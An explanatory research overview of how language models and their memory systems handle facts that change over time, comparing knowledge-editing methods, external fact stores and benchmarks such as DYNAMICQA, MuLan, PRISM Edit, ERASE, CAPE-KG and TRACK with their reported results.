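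After the general election of July 2024, Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as prime minister of the United Kingdom. An editor who overwrites the old triple gives the model the new prime minister, but the model may then also name Starmer when someone asks who held the office in 2023. The edit adds one truth and removes another. Adding dates keeps both:

| Subject | Relation | Object | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
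| United Kingdom | prime minister | Rishi Sunak | October 2022 to July 2024 |
| United Kingdom | prime minister | Keir Starmer | from July 2024 |

*TOKI* (2026), a design for the long-term memory of AI agents, treats two facts as contradictory only if they have the same subject and relation, different objects, and overlapping time periods. Sunak's period ends when Starmer's begins, so the two facts are compatible. The design also stores a separate system time for each fact to distinguish a change in the world from a late correction of the record.

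The definition is too strict for relations that allow several objects at once. If someone has two sisters, it would count the two entries under "sister" as contradictory. Dates also don't resolve disagreements about the same point in time, such as which ethnic group lactose intolerance affects most.

A model can learn to use dates without aiming at truth. Texts from 2023 name Sunak as UK prime minister and texts from 2025 name Starmer, so the date helps a model predict the next word, just as clues about style or source do.

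### How models treat changing facts

Two research groups tested whether text in the prompt can override what a model remembers, and reached opposite conclusions about changing facts. Marjanović and colleagues built DYNAMICQA, a set of 5,689 questions, and found changing facts harder to override than stable ones. *MuLan* (2024), with about 49,000 facts, found them easier to override. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, repeated both studies and applied each study's measures to the other's data.

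One DYNAMICQA measure counts how often a model changes its answer to match a passage that contradicts its original answer. MuLan measures update success on facts that the model answers correctly and with high confidence. It puts a false version of each fact into a prompt of the form "Imagine that … Then …" and counts how often the model completes the sentence with the false answer. The table shows both measures for the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

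| Data and type of fact | Answer changed to match the passage | Update success |
|---|---|---|
| DYNAMICQA, stable | 72.5% | 44.3% |
| DYNAMICQA, changing | 57.7% | 26.6% |
| DYNAMICQA, disputed | 51.3% | not tested |
| MuLan, one stable answer | 70.4% | 38.7% |
| MuLan, several stable answers | 55.7% | 40.0% |
| MuLan, changing | 79.5% | 52.4% |

For this model, changing facts are harder to override in DYNAMICQA and easier to override in MuLan, whichever measure one uses.

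The MuLan collection identifies changing facts by Wikidata relations whose correct object varies over time, while DYNAMICQA identifies them by how often Wikipedia editors altered them. In DYNAMICQA, 1,369 of the 2,495 "changing" facts have an edit count of 2, only one more than the stable facts. Many of those edits may be corrections or synonyms. A film's director, for example, does not change after the film's release. MuLan is therefore better evidence about facts that really change.

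Its result still does not hold for every model. Dey and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 3, and only the four-billion-parameter model had clearly higher update success for changing facts than for facts with one stable answer (47.4% against 37.7%). In the one-billion and 12-billion-parameter models, the two rates differed by less than a percentage point. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether supplied text reliably resolves conflicts over time. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) also object, in *When Facts Change*, that tests built on sources such as Wikidata favour popular people and places, which models memorise easily.

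When a question had several right answers, Llama 2 kept exactly the same answer despite the passage in 19.1% of cases, compared with 2.7% for each of the other two types of MuLan fact. One possible reason is that a passage naming another answer does not imply that the model's own answer is wrong.

Models seem to encode whether a fact can change. *MuLan* found this information by training probes on models' internal representations. But the variety of a model's answers is a poor guide to whether a fact is changing or disputed. When Dey and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers to the same DYNAMICQA questions, answers about such facts did not consistently vary more in meaning.

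### Keeping both answers in the weights

If a model already uses dates, an editing method might be able to exploit this. *History Matters* (2023) gave an early description of the task. A model should preserve the order of events after one edit or several successive ones, and an editing method should also be able to extend the period during which a fact holds.

In *PRISM Edit*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for where Llama 3 8B uses the date. They ran the same noise-and-restore test as Meng and colleagues, but added noise to the subject and the date separately. The early feed-forward layers, where locate-then-edit methods make their changes, retrieved nearly the same representation of the subject for two different dates. Information about the date travelled separately, through attention, and influenced the answer later.

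This makes it hard to write a different value for each date. If $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ are the subject's keys under the two dates, an edit $\Delta W$ can separate the outputs by at most

$$\|\Delta W k_{\text{new}} - \Delta W k_{\text{old}}\| \le \|\Delta W\|\,\|k_{\text{new}} - k_{\text{old}}\| .$$

Huang and colleagues treat the last factor as roughly zero and call this a geometric limit, which is slightly too strong. The cosine similarity of the subject's representations was at least 0.97, so two such vectors of length 1 can be up to about 0.25 apart. An edit could use that difference, but it would have to change the weights much more, which would disturb other facts more.

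Their method, PRISM Edit, writes a single value and leaves the later layers to produce the answer for each date. It searches for the value that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda_{\text{old}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} + \lambda_{\text{bare}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{bare}} + \Omega .$$

The first two terms are the negative log probabilities of the new answer when the prompt has a recent date and of the old answer when it has an earlier date. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bare}}$ is the negative log probability of the new answer when the prompt has no date, $\Omega$ limits side effects, and the constants $\lambda$ set the weights. Both answers can be likely because the dates make their prompts different. In the Space Needle example, Paris and London were answers to the same prompt, so no value could make both likely.

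The table shows results on 1,000 real changes from Wikidata. The last column counts only the facts for which the model answered correctly for both dates.

| Method | New answer, recent date | Old answer, earlier date | New answer, no date | Both dated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| ROME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 11.9% | 13.4% | 14.9% | 4.0% |
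| AlphaEdit | 43.6% | 49.6% | 34.1% | 19.4% |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 37.4% |

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit received the old and new facts as two separate edits, which makes collisions likely between edits with nearly the same key. ROME probably scored zero because many successive edits damaged the model generally, since it lost even the historical answers to questions that the unedited model had answered correctly. PRISM Edit did much better but failed to give both answers for most facts. When Huang and colleagues replaced the new answers with invented ones, the share of facts with both answers right fell to 22.8%.

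A separate test gives good evidence that the edited model uses the date. Blocking attention to the date in layers 2 to 8 reduced how often the model got both answers right from 74% to 23%, while accuracy on undated questions stayed the same. The experiments cover only one change per fact, with dates given by year.

### Training on background stories

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, use a story that explains the change during training. Like CODE, their method uses a copy of the model with the story in its prompt to teach a student model without the story. Their method adds practice in using the new fact. If the story introduces Robert Sterling as the new head of McDonald's, a training question might ask for the slogan of the company he leads. To answer, the model must combine the new fact with its existing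 knowledge.

They tested the method on Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, using one set of realistic edits, such as new company heads with invented names, and one set of counterfactual edits from MQuAKE. The table gives accuracy on questions that require reasoning from the edited facts. All three rows for training on stories use the same teacher–student method. "Direct questions" ask only for the new fact.

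| Method | Realistic changes, immediate answer | Realistic changes, reasoning first | Counterfactual changes, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 4.3% | 3.6% | 14.2% |
| Stories, direct questions, answers only | 88.7% | 92.0% | 41.8% |
| Stories, multi-step questions, answers only | 93.8% | 94.4% | 43.6% |
| Stories, multi-step questions, answers and reasoning | not applicable | 89.8% | 83.0% |

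Multi-step practice helped most on questions that required two or three new facts at once. After multi-step practice with answers alone, the model got 99.0% of these questions right when it could reason during the test, compared with 84.4% after training on direct questions.

Scores for counterfactual changes were low because the model sometimes reverted to its earlier beliefs. An edit might claim that the official language of Japan is Swedish, or that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to the film director Vishal Bhardwaj. In the Thaw example, the model recalled the claim while reasoning, labelled it fictional and returned to its earlier belief. Training on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers largely prevented such reversals. This is an improvement for someone who wants the edit to succeed, but the reversal was more accurate because the claim was false.

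Stories worked better than isolated facts with every training method that Gao and colleagues compared. When the teacher model was given only an isolated fact, its output sometimes included a remark that it had to accept the user's claim even though the claim conflicted with the real world. The student model learned to treat the fact as a temporary instruction.

The tests measured whether the model recalled the new fact, reasoned from it and preserved neighbouring facts. They included no questions about who had held a post before the change, so they cannot show whether the model keeps the old version as history. Gao and colleagues also report that the trained model sometimes applied new facts where they did not belong. They write that a series of conflicting edits would still require a coherent model of the world in which facts have dates.

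### Keeping facts outside the model

Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, argue that developers should not rely on editing to keep models accurate. If most people write that Los Angeles is the capital of California, a model trained to predict text *should* produce the same claim, although the capital is Sacramento. Facts also change too fast to edit one by one. Wikidata alone had more than 107 million entries in October 2023, and choosing which ones to edit introduces its own bias.

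Some researchers prefer to keep facts in an external database that the model searches before it answers. Changing a fact then means updating the database, and the model can cite its sources so that readers can judge them.

Some of Pinter and Elhadad's objections to editing apply to stores too. They point out that working out all the consequences of a new fact is computationally hard, a result from research on symbolic databases. A store makes each entry easy to change, but it does not identify the other entries that must change with it.

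Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, built a system called ERASE to deal with this. An ordinary retrieval system adds new documents and keeps the old ones, so it may find an article that still names Elizabeth II as head of state. ERASE revises the store whenever a document arrives:

1. It retrieves the stored facts most similar to the new document.
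2. A language model decides whether the document supports each fact, contradicts it or leaves it unaffected. The system records the verdict with a date. If the document contradicts a fact, the language model may also rewrite the fact so that it is true again.
3. The language model extracts new facts from the document and adds them.

When ERASE marks a fact as false, it keeps the fact's dated history, which is available to the model when it answers. If it rewrites the fact instead, the new entry replaces the old one and starts a new history, so the earlier version is lost. In both cases ERASE follows the newest document, and it has no rule for weighing a careful source against a careless one.

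The researchers tested ERASE on a stream of 1,149 news articles, with questions whose wrong options had been true earlier or would become true later. By the end of the stream, ERASE was about 13 percentage points more accurate than ordinary retrieval with Mixtral and about six points more accurate with Llama 3 8B.

ERASE did less well with changes that a document only implies. In artificial conversations, Bob might mention a new job at Google without saying that Mary, who works there, is now his colleague. On facts that had changed once in this indirect way, Mixtral was right 20.1% of the time with ERASE, 20.9% with ordinary retrieval, and 43.2% when it could read the entire conversation. The retrieval step often missed the facts that needed to change, and the language models struggled to infer the consequences.

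Deng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, store facts as a graph of triples instead of sentences. Their system, CAPE-KG, keeps the original facts in a base graph and puts the edits for each case, such as a particular user or field of work, in a separate layer. Within a case, the current edit always takes precedence, and the base graph supplies the answer if there is no edit. The system can therefore store K-pop's origin as Turkey in one case and Germany in another. KEDKG, an earlier system with a single graph, had to discard one of the two edits.

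On counterfactual MQuAKE questions, with Llama 2 as the language model, KEDKG's accuracy fell from 66.8% with one edit at a time to 48.3% with all edits together. CAPE-KG stayed at about 78%, largely because it is designed so that it can match each question to its case and ignore the other edits. In a GPT-3.5 version of CAPE-KG, removing the update rules lowered accuracy with all edits together from 79.0% to 74.3%, while removing the special retrieval method lowered it to 51.9%. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding the relevant edit rather than from settling conflicts.

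### When the store and the model disagree

Pinter and Elhadad concede that an external store creates a new conflict, because the model's answer may come from the store, its weights or a mixture of the two, even if they contradict each other. Obsolete facts may prevail if they appeared often in training. In one experiment that Pinter and Elhadad cite, GPT-3 often used the retrieved text correctly but also often repeated outdated information from memory.

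*Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) summarises later research, which found that models can follow supplied text when it is coherent and unambiguous. But using a fact in a chain of reasoning is harder than repeating it. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with TRACK, a benchmark of 1,500 problems divided equally between general knowledge, programming and mathematics. One type of question asks where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born, and a model that still identifies Sunak as prime minister will start from the wrong person.

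For each problem, the researchers asked the model ten times about each fact it would need. They counted a fact as missing if the correct answer was not the most frequent one. They then gave the model the full problem twice, once with the missing facts in the prompt and once without. The table shows the share of problems in which the final answer was right and the reasoning contained all the required facts.

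| Model | General knowledge, without → with facts | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 12.5% → 13.1% | 18.7% → 18.1% | 34.8% → 33.4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 4.5% → 83.6% | 17.4% → 18.3% | 48.3% → 49.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 10.3% → 77.7% | 27.2% → 27.8% | 68.8% → 70.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.9% → 70.8% | 35.9% → 36.8% | 79.3% → 86.4% |

Supplying the facts was enough for three of the four models on most general-knowledge questions, but it made almost no difference in programming, where programs often failed for other reasons. OpenAI's o4-mini used all the required facts in 77.0% of programming problems but met both criteria in only 40.6%.

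Irrelevant facts in the prompt also lowered some models' scores. When Feng and colleagues combined the missing facts from all 500 general-knowledge questions, the smallest Qwen3 fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1 mini stayed at 70.8%. This matters for external stores because a large one may return many facts unrelated to the question.

Errors also spread to later steps. On average, models directly failed to use 8% to 15% of the required facts, depending on the subject, and missed another 8% to 32% because an earlier step had gone wrong. *M-TRACE*, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, describes a similar problem with dates, in which a model adopts the wrong point in time early and carries it through the rest of its reasoning.

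TRACK does not show how much of the failure comes from conflict with memory. A "missing" fact may be one that the model stored incorrectly or one that it never learned, and only an incorrect memory conflicts with the supplied text. The large gains of the smallest Qwen3 also suggest that outdated memories do not always override the supplied text. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

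### Who or what chooses the version

The methods that store more than one version still need something to select the answer.

| Method | What happens to the older version | What selects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM Edit | It stays in the weights, tied to its date | The date in the question, or the editor's default |
| Background stories | It may survive as history, but nobody has tested this | The new answer in the training data |
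| ERASE | It stays with a "false" mark, or disappears in a rewrite | The newest document |
| CAPE-KG | It stays in the base graph | The case to which the question belongs |

Gao and colleagues train the model on background stories towards a single new state of affairs, and ERASE is meant to keep only currently true facts in its store, so both assume one consistent world. PRISM Edit assumes one world with a history, in which each question has one right answer per date. That fits a change of prime minister, but the editor still decides what an undated question means. Without the method's term for undated questions, the model gave the new answer to at most 45% of them.

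CAPE-KG allows cases to contradict one another but assumes that the facts within each case are consistent. Whoever assigns a question to a case therefore chooses which version of a fact to use. With external stores in general, the people who maintain the store make that choice, and readers can also make it if the model cites its sources.

Conflicts are still hardest to resolve when sources disagree about the same point in time. A store can keep both claims with their sources, and the model can report the disagreement, but none of these four methods has a rule for choosing which source to trust.
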